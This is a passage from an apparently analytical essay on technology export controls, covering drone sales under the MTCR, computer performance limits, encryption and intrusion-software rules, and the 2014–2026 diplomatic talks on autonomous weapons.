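A lower threshold would not have solved the problem. Small drones use motors, batteries, cameras and radio links that hobbyists and manufacturers buy in the millions, and a licensing officer cannot tell from an order for motors what the buyer will build. A limit low enough to cover an armed racing drone would also cover the drones that inspect roofs and spray crops. The MTCR still serves its original purpose of controlling systems that could deliver nuclear weapons, since none of these drones could carry a first-generation nuclear bomb.

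### Sellers outside the MTCR

China has never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime. It sold armed drones to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Egypt and others, several of which had failed to get them from the United States. One of its main export models, the Wing Loong II, has an advertised payload of 480 kilograms, just under the regime's Category I limit. Israel, another major exporter, follows the regime's guidelines without being a member. Iran does not follow them, and has supplied drones to Russia and to the Houthi movement in Yemen. In September 2019, an attack with drones and cruise missiles briefly halved Saudi Arabia's oil output. The Houthis claimed responsibility, while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran.

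Turkey's case weakens the argument that the MTCR is to blame for lost American sales. Turkey is a member, and it can sell the TB2 to dozens of countries because the aircraft falls in Category II. American companies could have built a similar drone.

### The American reinterpretations

The United States first tried to change the rules by agreement. After two years of talks had failed, President Trump acted alone in July 2020, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Eases Export Controls on Drones*. Later changes went further:

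| Date | American change |
|---|---|
| 24 July 2020 | Treats selected Category I drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II |
| 3 January 2025 | Gives officials more freedom to export missiles and launcher technology to chosen partners |
| 15 September 2025 | Reviews exports of large drones as if they were fighter aircraft |
| 20 January 2026 | Lets companies sell more civilian drones to allies without a licence |
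| 13 August 2026 | Frees most drones with under three hours' endurance and under 300 km range from licensing for most countries |

The 2020 speed limit was meant to separate drones from cruise missiles, most of which fly faster. Christopher Ford, the State Department official responsible for the policy, defended it in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) by arguing that a threshold from the 1980s no longer suited drones. Biden kept the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*.

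The September 2025 policy applied the old exemption for piloted aircraft to drones. Its supporters argue that if a country may buy an F-16, there is little sense in refusing it a slower drone that carries less. Al-Monitor's *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reports that the decision opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. An American official said that the United States would become the main supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* had called for more radical changes than those of 2020, arguing that supplying American missiles and drones to chosen countries would help the United States compete with its rivals.

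Critics fear that exceptions will undermine the MTCR. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports criticism that the 2020 change gave other countries more ways around the regime's intent. Van Diepen made a similar criticism of Biden's memorandum in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, warning that loosening policies in place since 1993 might "boomerang". A government that classifies its own large drones as aircraft has a weaker case for objecting if Russia or China relabels cruise missiles to avoid the controls. Dent and Rumley, of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, welcomed the 2025 change but wanted new nonproliferation standards and safeguards to go with it.

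The claim about lost markets is partly right. American refusals left room for China, and a buyer with a Chinese drone is no less armed than one with an American drone. But the MTCR was only one obstacle to American sales. Chinese drones were much cheaper, and the United States reportedly refused Jordan's request for the Predator XP, an unarmed model that its maker had designed to stay out of Category I. Jordan then bought Chinese drones. After the 2020 change, the United States approved the sale of 18 MQ-9s to the United Arab Emirates, but the deal stalled over other conditions.

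The critics are right about the precedent, but "the last common rule" overstates what the United States removed. The guidelines still exist, and the new American regulations still control drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The dispute is also mostly about large drones that only governments can afford, and cheap drones would have spread in much the same way without the American reinterpretation.

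### Licensing in 2026

The two American rules of 2026 concern cheaper drones. In January, the Commerce Department observed that consumers could now buy capabilities it had once considered sensitive, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026). In August, it raised the flight endurance at which its national security controls begin from 30 minutes to three hours. It kept stricter controls on drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers and navigation equipment because a buyer could purchase a cheap drone just to remove these parts, according to Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs*. On the same day, Trump imposed tariffs on imported drones and parts. The government wanted to build up an American drone industry as well as update old rules.

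China, which makes most of the world's small drones and many of their parts, has more control over this market than the MTCR's founders do. On 19 October 2026 its Commerce Ministry announced new licensing rules that take effect on 18 November. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the rules tighten controls on riskier items and simplify exports of common civilian ones. The rules cover long-endurance drones, autopilots, certain engines and, according to Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026), communication systems.

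China could use export licensing to restrict the supply of drone parts to both armies in Ukraine. *Licensed, not banned* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukraine's sanctions commissioner says the list of controlled parts includes the engines in Russia's version of the Shahed, and sees this as an opportunity for Kyiv. The licensing rule lets China stop those shipments but does not oblige it to. China can also refuse licenses for exports to Ukraine, whose manufacturers have relied heavily on Chinese parts.

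## Computers, encryption and intrusion software

The American limit on computer exports rose almost a thousandfold in the ten years after 1992, and ordinary computers kept reaching it. The MTCR's missile limits of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres, by contrast, have not changed since 1987. Because officials wrote the computer limit as a single number and kept changing it, it provides the clearest record of how a control threshold moved as a technology became cheaper. Encryption and hacking tools were harder to control because anyone can copy software for almost nothing.

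### Computers during the Cold War

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. Members shared a list of controlled goods, and each could block another's sale. Computers were on the list because weapons designers, codebreakers and submarine hunters needed them. Until the mid-1980s an American company had to get approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country, and approval depended partly on politics. The Ford administration let Control Data sell large machines to the Soviet oil and gas industry. Carter and Reagan cancelled a number of sales over human rights and the invasion of Afghanistan.

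In *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart judged that these controls had worked better than anyone could reasonably have expected. They knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. Supercomputers were easy to track because manufacturers sold only a few, each needed special power and cooling, and the maker's own engineers had to install and service it. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), McLoughlin and Fergusson cite the very poor state of Soviet-bloc technology after 1989 as further evidence. That evidence is weaker, because the Soviet chip industry had many problems of its own.

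Nobody could trace millions of personal computers sold through many shops, so in January 1985 the US Commerce Department freed models like the IBM PC-XT from licensing. Supercomputers remained under control. Japanese companies had begun to build them, and in 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their supercomputer exports. At first the two countries controlled the ten or so fastest models by name, but in 1991 they switched to a performance threshold.

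### The MTOPS limits

The number was a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials calculated from its hardware. It let them compare very different machines without knowing what anyone would run on them. From 1996 the United States also sorted countries into four tiers. Allies in the first tier could buy computers freely, while countries like Iran and North Korea in the fourth could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about the third tier, which had roughly fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

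| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous limit | What needed a licence or special safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – | Any machine defined as a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 | The same |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 | Sales to civilian buyers in the third tier |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 | The same |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 | Sales to any buyer in the third tier |
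| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 | The same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 | The same |

The limit rose by a factor of 974 between 1992 and 2002, doubling about once a year. The first two figures define a supercomputer and the later ones apply to particular countries, so the rise since 1996 is a fairer measure. The limit rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002, a factor of 27, doubling about every fifteen months. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, many office computers would have needed a licence to be exported to China.

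The limit stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years and then rose five times in two and a half years. Congress contributed to the delays. After reports that American computers had reached Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories, it required exporters to notify the government before selling faster machines to the third tier, and made the president wait six months before raising the notification level. At a rate of doubling every fifteen months, computers got about a third faster during the wait.

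### When a limit makes sense

Goodman and colleagues proposed setting the speed limit between two bounds. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computers already too widely sold to control, and the upper bound is the speed that a worrying military application needs. If the lower bound is higher than the upper one, no limit will work, because buyers can already get a computer fast enough for that application.

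To find the lower bound, they looked at how many machines of a given type existed, how small and cheap they were, whether dealers sold them, and how easily owners could upgrade them. Upgrading mattered because a customer could import a small, legal version and add processors later. They assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, when a second-hand market had developed. For the upper bound, they asked people who did the military work for the least powerful computer they could manage with.

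According to their figures, applications such as radar imaging and the development of acoustic sensors need at least 7,000 MTOPS, while applications such as military weather forecasting and simulating nuclear blasts need 10,000 to 15,000.

| Year | Lower bound (MTOPS) | Can a limit still protect the first group? | Can it still protect the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | Yes | Yes |
| 1996 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
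| 1997 | 7,600 | Mostly no | Yes |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | No | No |

In 1995 the government could therefore have chosen any limit between 4,200 and 7,000. The authors saw little reason to choose the lowest, since hardly any military application needed between 4,000 and 7,000, and a higher limit would last longer, though only until about the end of 1996. They thought machines might become uncontrollable one year after launch instead of two. In that case, limits below 7,000 would go out of date during 1996, but they expected a limit of 7,000 to hold until early 1997.

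In January 1996 the government set the limit for civilian buyers in the third tier at 7,000 MTOPS, the top of the range, and the limit for military buyers at 2,000, less than half its lower bound. A limit that low could make honest sellers check their customers, but it couldn't keep the machines from a determined buyer. Russia evaded the licensing rules and installed 16 IBM computers at its nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov. After two years of negotiation it agreed to move them to a commercial centre. In 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that ran the controls, acknowledged that machines above 2,000 MTOPS were as widely available as Goodman and colleagues had predicted, but it still had to inspect exported ones. By January 2002 the bureau had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for computers that no longer needed a licence.

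The method also showed that the original reasons for the controls had mostly gone. A country could design its first nuclear weapon with computers that anyone could buy, and people with slide rules had designed the first American bombs. Codebreakers could use networks of ordinary workstations. The controls could still affect more advanced work, such as improving an existing nuclear arsenal or processing radar signals aboard an aircraft, where the computer also had to be small and light.

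A second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer 1998), concluded that controls on hardware were still viable but much weaker than before. High-performance computers had plenty of military applications, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile country was likely to pursue, and that would be badly hampered without a computer the United States could still control.

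By then the government was paying attention mainly to the lower bound. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, explains how officials set the limit of 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000. Manufacturers expected to be selling a 26,000-MTOPS machine widely by early 2001, so officials set the limit slightly higher. The 1998 study had identified 47 military applications run on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report to Congress did not assess how any specific one could affect American security. The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's new processors.

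This was sensible if nobody could have controlled those machines, but officials never had to prove that. GAO complained that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". A company that wanted to sell a faster computer could argue that it would soon be widely available, and the government had no agreed way to test that claim.

Companies had complained about the cost of export controls for years. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that the whole system cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. For computers, at least, the burden later became small. In the 2004 fiscal year, American companies applied for licences to send China about $35 million worth of computer equipment, technology and software, while the United States exported $780 million worth of computers and components there in 2004. The value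 of licence applications was so low partly because of the higher limits.

### Linking ordinary machines together

A buyer who can't get one fast computer can link many slow ones. Software, some of it free on the internet by 1995, divides the problem among the machines, and a network carries data between them. Every component can be legal to export on its own. Goodman and colleagues pointed out that a network of computers is only as controllable as its most controllable part, so most of these clusters can't be controlled.

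They nonetheless left clusters out of their lower bound, because clusters were bad at some of the work that mattered. In weather forecasting, each part of the atmosphere affects its neighbors, so the processors constantly have to exchange results and spend much of their time waiting. One cluster on an ordinary office network took four times as long as a single-processor Cray supercomputer, and gained little from more than eight processors. Clusters did much better on problems that could be divided into independent pieces, such as trying possible keys to a code.

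The performance limits on computer exports were reasonable in 1995 but soon out of date. In May 1999 the Commerce Department's technical advisers reported that people had built computer clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) from readily available parts, when the limit for civilian buyers in China was 7,000. Even the limit of August 2000 was less than half what a cluster could reach, and GAO called the system ineffective. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, although running one was harder than building it. The 70,000 figure therefore overstates what a cluster could do with some military problems, but the gap was so wide that the limit was still ineffective.

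India started building its own parallel computers because foreign machines were expensive and came with restrictive conditions. Its weather service received a Cray in 1986, under security conditions that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Indian engineers combined commercially available processors to build the Param supercomputer, introduced in 1992. Later buyers included Germany, Russia and Britain.

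CoCom dissolved in 1994 because its members no longer agreed on whom to control. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which also covers conventional weapons and includes Russia, succeeded it in 1996. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods and report some of their sales and refusals. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, and unlike in CoCom, no member can block another's exports. In December 2005 the members replaced MTOPS with a weighted count of calculations per second, in trillions. The new measure fixed some technical faults, but governments still had to keep raising the limit. The United States chose performance limits again when it restricted exports of AI chips in 2022.

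### Encryption

The United States also used a numerical limit to control encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War, American law classed encryption as a weapon, and mainly armies, diplomats and banks used it. In the 1990s, software companies wanted to put it into web browsers and email. From 1992, the government readily approved exports of mass-market software only if its encryption keys were at most 40 bits long.

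The official case for controlling encryption came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which read foreign communications, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which tapped the phones of suspected kidnappers, drug traffickers and terrorists. Both would lose information if everyone used strong encryption. They knew that a careful spy could already get strong encryption. But most people use whatever comes with their software, so controls that kept it out of standard products could preserve much of the agencies' access. This argument was better than critics usually admitted, because it held even if some people got around the controls.

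Weak keys left honest users exposed to attack. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. Each extra bit doubles the number an attacker has to try but adds almost no work for the user. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, found the 40-bit key to a test message in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines, most of them otherwise idle. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

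Falling computer prices hurt the people who obeyed the limit on key length. If the limit was low enough for the NSA to break messages quickly, a criminal gang would be able to do the same a few years later. To keep an attack equally expensive, the government would have had to allow one more bit every fifteen months, judging by how fast the MTOPS limit on computer performance rose after 1996.

American companies objected that they were losing customers to foreign competitors. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, although many of these were weak or obscure. Some American companies sold the weaker export version at home too, because maintaining two versions was expensive. In 1993 the government suggested a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would provide strong encryption but leave a copy of each key with government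 agencies. Few people outside the government wanted it, and foreign customers had little reason to buy encryption that the US government could unlock.

Civil liberties groups argued that the controls restricted speech as well as trade. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for strong encryption, and copies soon left the country over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. The rules exempted printed books, so Zimmermann's supporters printed the program, posted the books to Europe and scanned the pages there. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the text that programmers write, was constitutionally protected speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The full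 court then agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling never settled the law.

In January 2000 the government gave up most of the controls. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, and programmers could publish source code if they notified the government. Sales to seven countries it accused of supporting terrorism stayed illegal. The controls had given the agencies some years in which most ordinary products offered foreigners only weak protection, and police have complained about unreadable messages ever since. In 2015 researchers found that the controls had also created an unforeseen security flaw. Attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-strength keys, because programmers had never removed them.

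### Intrusion software

In 2013 the Wassenaar members tried to control software again, this time for reasons of human rights as well as security. Western companies were legally selling spying programs to governments that used them against their critics. Protesters who broke into Egypt's state security offices in 2011 had found an offer for FinFisher, a European program that can take over a phone or computer. Researchers later found traces of FinFisher in messages to Bahraini activists, and traces of a similar program from the Italian company Hacking Team on the devices of journalists in Morocco.

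The new entry defined intrusion software as software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections, and then either takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. It controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate such software, and the technology for developing it. It did not control the intrusion software itself, so carrying an infected phone across a border would not count as exporting controlled software.

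Security researchers objected that the definition described their own work. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a program that gets past a device's protections and makes the device run instructions from outside. A company that tests its customers' defences does the same with their permission. The definition did not mention who was doing this or why, which is what distinguishes such work from an attack.

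The American version of the rule, which the Commerce Department proposed in May 2015, would have made the problem worse. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and exports of tools with previously unknown attack methods would generally have been refused. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed permission to explain it to the company, or even to a foreign colleague in the same office. Failing to get a required licence could have been a crime. Delays would also have helped attackers, who ignore licensing rules. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences, and nearly all of the more than 260 public comments criticised the proposal.

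Supporters replied that published research was exempt and that the drafters had never meant to cover defenders. European governments had begun applying the entry with less trouble, partly because they read it more narrowly, so the American drafting was partly to blame. The researchers' objection to the original text also had some merit, because scientists shouldn't have to rely on officials to read a criminal law generously.

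The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and the United States asked the other members to rewrite the entry. In December 2017 the members exempted the sharing of technology for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. They also replaced "operation" with "command and control", to focus the entry on systems that direct intrusion software on other people's devices, and excluded ordinary software updates. The United States brought its own version into force in March 2022. The new text protects researchers much better because it depends partly on purpose, like the general-purpose criterion in the biological and chemical treaties. But it also gives more weight to exporters' claims about purpose, which are hard to check.

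A better definition of intrusion software does not prevent sales that the exporting government approves of. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence and revoked it only in 2016, after leaked files revealed the company's customers. Israel, which follows Wassenaar's lists without being a member, licensed NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it on journalists and opposition politicians.

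Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to address the market for commercial hacking tools more directly. Governments, companies and campaigners use it to discuss how states should license, buy and use these tools. In April 2025, more than twenty governments supported a code of practice in Paris. Under the code, states should control exports, oversee their own police and intelligence agencies, and avoid buying from irresponsible sellers. The organizers planned to write similar guidance for the industry next.

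This approach accepts that states will go on buying hacking tools. It avoids the dispute over definitions by focusing on how buyers and sellers behave, and governments could do more to change irresponsible companies by spending less with them than by requiring licences. But Israel was not among the code's first supporters, and in 2026 the commitments are still voluntary, with no inspectors and no penalty for governments that ignore them.

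## Autonomous weapons

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. It matches its sensor data against a target description that people supplied in advance, so the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Stuart Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley who campaigns for a ban, compares such a weapon to a chess program, whose author presses "start" but doesn't choose the moves.

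Most of the drones used in Ukraine don't fit this definition. A Shahed usually flies to coordinates that a person has chosen, and a pilot steers a small attack drone using video from its camera. But the same aircraft can carry software that does the pilot's job. An inspector may not be able to tell by looking at a drone whether it is autonomous, which would make any ban hard to verify.

### The open letter of 2015

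On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, Russell and his fellow researcher Toby Walsh announced an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". By Russell's count, 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people eventually signed it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) based its case against autonomous weapons mainly on their low cost. It argued that, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or rare raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. If any major military power pushed ahead, the letter warned, an arms race would be virtually inevitable. The weapons would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords. The letter called them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Its signatories compared themselves to the chemists and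 biologists who had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

"Autonomous Weapons: An Open Letter from AI & Robotics Researchers" (2015) was right that these weapons require no material like enriched uranium that governments could control. But raw materials are only one cost, and the letter claimed only that significant military powers could mass-produce the weapons. It expected terrorists and warlords to acquire weapons made by others.

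Russell also argued that autonomy removes the need for a pilot for each drone. Ten thousand piloted drones need about ten thousand trained pilots to attack all at once. Finding the pilots is harder than buying the drones, which at about $500 each would cost $5 million, roughly the price of one Turkish TB2. In an interview with Crowder (2017), Russell compared autonomy to the way Google serves a billion customers without a billion employees. He imagined quadcopters smaller than a tin of shoe polish, each carrying three grams of explosive, and thought a shipping container could hold a million of them. An attacker could tell them to kill only men of a certain age, or only members of one ethnic group.

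The same argument implies that autonomy does little for a small group. Russell told Crowder that anyone with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who would be more effective for now. The extra danger comes from people who can get tens of thousands of drones. He therefore thought a treaty could work like the Chemical Weapons Convention, which keeps large quantities off the market even though the recipes are public. Manufacturers would check their customers and report large orders.

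That comparison has become weaker since 2017. A factory producing tonnes of sarin has no legitimate purpose, but Ukraine legally makes huge numbers of small drones for human pilots to fly. A government with that many piloted drones could make some of them autonomous with new software and perhaps a better processor.

### An appeal to self-interest

Russell had taken the argument to diplomats in Geneva in 2015. He doubted that moral arguments would persuade governments that distrusted one another's morals, so he appealed to their interest in not creating a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked his presentation, but the Americans and British did not. He suspected that they wanted to stay ahead of potential enemies who would develop AI weapons.

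He hoped the American and British governments would change their minds, because he believed both had already accepted the same argument about biological weapons. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that these weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread. Nixon renounced them three years later, and Britain helped start the talks on a treaty.

The precedent is less encouraging than Russell suggests, because the doubtful military value of biological weapons seems to have influenced Nixon's decision more than their cheapness did. Few generals have such doubts about autonomous weapons. A government that expects a weapon to win battles has to weigh that advantage against the risk of others getting the weapon, and in 2015 the Americans and British had reason to think they would get autonomous weapons first.

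### *Slaughterbots* and the reply

In November 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute showed diplomats in Geneva a short film called *Slaughterbots*. In it, a salesman demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognizes a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use such drones against the US Congress and university students. According to Russell, the Russian ambassador angrily replied that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Russell guessed that a wartime crash program could mass-produce them in less than two years.

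Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, thought the technology existed but the scenario was science fiction. He published his reply on 22 December 2017 as IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions that he thought the film depended on:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
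- Nobody has an effective defence against them.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre considered these questionable at best. The American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or net small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He conceded that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and argued that the technology was "already too ubiquitous to stop". On this view, a treaty would come too late to stop the crude weapons, and ordinary security could keep sophisticated ones from terrorists.

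Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark soon answered him. In a passage quoted in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), they argued that a few people could launch unlimited numbers of weapons, an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". They also pointed out that manufacturers were already mass-producing the Switchblade, an American drone designed to kill people, with a wingspan of 0.6 metres. This fairly answered the claim that governments would not build such weapons, but a soldier guides the Switchblade, and it is much larger than the drone in the film.

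Russell had told Crowder that he knew of no defence that worked against a large swarm. A naval laser could shoot down one fairly large drone at a time. Defensive swarms would have to wait near every possible target.

The war in Ukraine has since tested parts of both arguments. Governments have mass-produced small lethal drones by the million, although most have pilots and are used against soldiers. Defences have also mattered, since most of Ukraine's small attack drones miss. But jamming works mainly by cutting the link between drone and pilot, so it is much less effective against a drone that needs no pilot. This has given both armies a strong reason to add autonomy. Choussat (2026) argues that most of the technology for a real slaughterbot now exists, and points to fist-sized aircraft and semi-autonomous Russian weapons already at the front.

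No terrorist is publicly known to have launched an autonomous swarm, so Scharre has been right about terrorists so far. The most important case for Russell's argument is an attack on a city by thousands of small autonomous drones at once, and it remains unclear whether any defence would protect against that.

It is also hard to establish how often autonomous weapons have killed people. A 2021 UN report described how Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020. Russell counts this as an autonomous attack, but the report doesn't make clear whether the drones chose their own targets.

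### Cheapness and human control

Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons have spent much more time on human control and the laws of war than on how cheap the weapons are. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid disproportionate harm and to take precautions. Critics doubt that a machine can make these judgments, and ask who would be responsible if it got them wrong. Many also object on principle to letting a machine decide to kill. The American and British delegations have answered that automatic target recognition could be more accurate than a tired or frightened soldier, and so protect civilians.

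Russell thinks both sides have focused on the wrong question. The claim about accuracy assumes that armies will use autonomous weapons about as often as they use piloted drones, and against similar targets. If the weapons are cheap enough for many more people to use, total civilian deaths could rise even if each weapon makes fewer mistakes. Better target recognition could reduce those mistakes, but it would also make it easier to single out one ethnic group, which could increase the danger of mass killing.

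The two concerns also lead to different rules. A requirement for human control would cover submarines and quadcopters alike, while a rule against cheap mass killing could ban only small weapons that target people. In late 2019 Russell and others, including some opponents of a ban, discussed a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. Their model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Inspectors could check size much more easily than software, and the major powers could keep their autonomous tanks and aircraft. Russell thought this better than nothing, but expected manufacturers to build weapons just above the minimum and a black market to appear. Agreeing to such a minimum would also mean accepting that machines may decide whom to kill.

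Legal questions dominate partly because the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons causing excessive suffering or indiscriminate harm, such as mines and blinding lasers. Neither criterion depends on a weapon's price. The spread of autonomous weapons does come up occasionally. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that before the 2026 conference, the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states banned them.

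### The talks from 2014 to 2026

CCW members first discussed autonomous weapons in May 2014, and a group of government experts took over in November 2017. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles. These affirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Another principle is that states should consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring the weapons. The principles also include a provision, similar to the peaceful-use clauses in older treaties, that policy measures should not hamper access to peaceful uses of the technology.

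The members decide by consensus, so supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In July 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. It would ban weapons that work without human control and can't comply with the laws of war, and regulate other autonomous weapons. That December the Assembly voted by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask him for a report. Russia and India voted against. A second resolution passed by 166 to 3 in December 2024 and led to consultations in New York. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a call to negotiate an instrument, with the support of 163 states. The votes show wide support for rules, but the resolutions don't oblige any state to negotiate.

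In September 2026 the experts in Geneva agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the text, and that the two countries removed a requirement for a human to check targets identified by AI before a strike.

### Who wants what

About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for negotiations. The Red Cross supports banning unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and restricting others.

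The United States mostly prefers to let each state impose its own controls under existing law, according to a *Guardian* report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Its existing policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate. Britain has also argued that existing law is enough, and Russia and Israel have opposed binding rules too. Russian delegates have argued that a treaty might interfere with peaceful uses of AI. Russell responds that the Biological Weapons Convention has not stopped biological research.

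China, Iran and Ukraine said they supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. China's position may commit it to little, because the definition of autonomous weapons it proposed in 2018 covers only those that nobody can stop once they have started. Reports about France and Germany conflict. Both reportedly joined a call by 50 states in October for a strict negotiating mandate, but the *Guardian* later listed them, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. France was promoting a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, which may explain the conflicting reports about its position.

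### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' draft. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Members then did much of the week's work in informal meetings. The United States proposed a five-year timetable. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

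*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
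| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference adopted the last version early on Saturday 21 November. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the year, will miss his target.

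The consensus rule shaped this result more than the balance of opinion did. Any of the 128 parties could have blocked the decision, so the majority had to keep weakening its proposal until Russia accepted it. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that the Russians obstructed deliberately while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. Because nobody voted, other reluctant governments didn't have to reveal whether they would have refused a binding mandate. The next stage also requires consensus, so Russia or the United States can still block a protocol in 2028.

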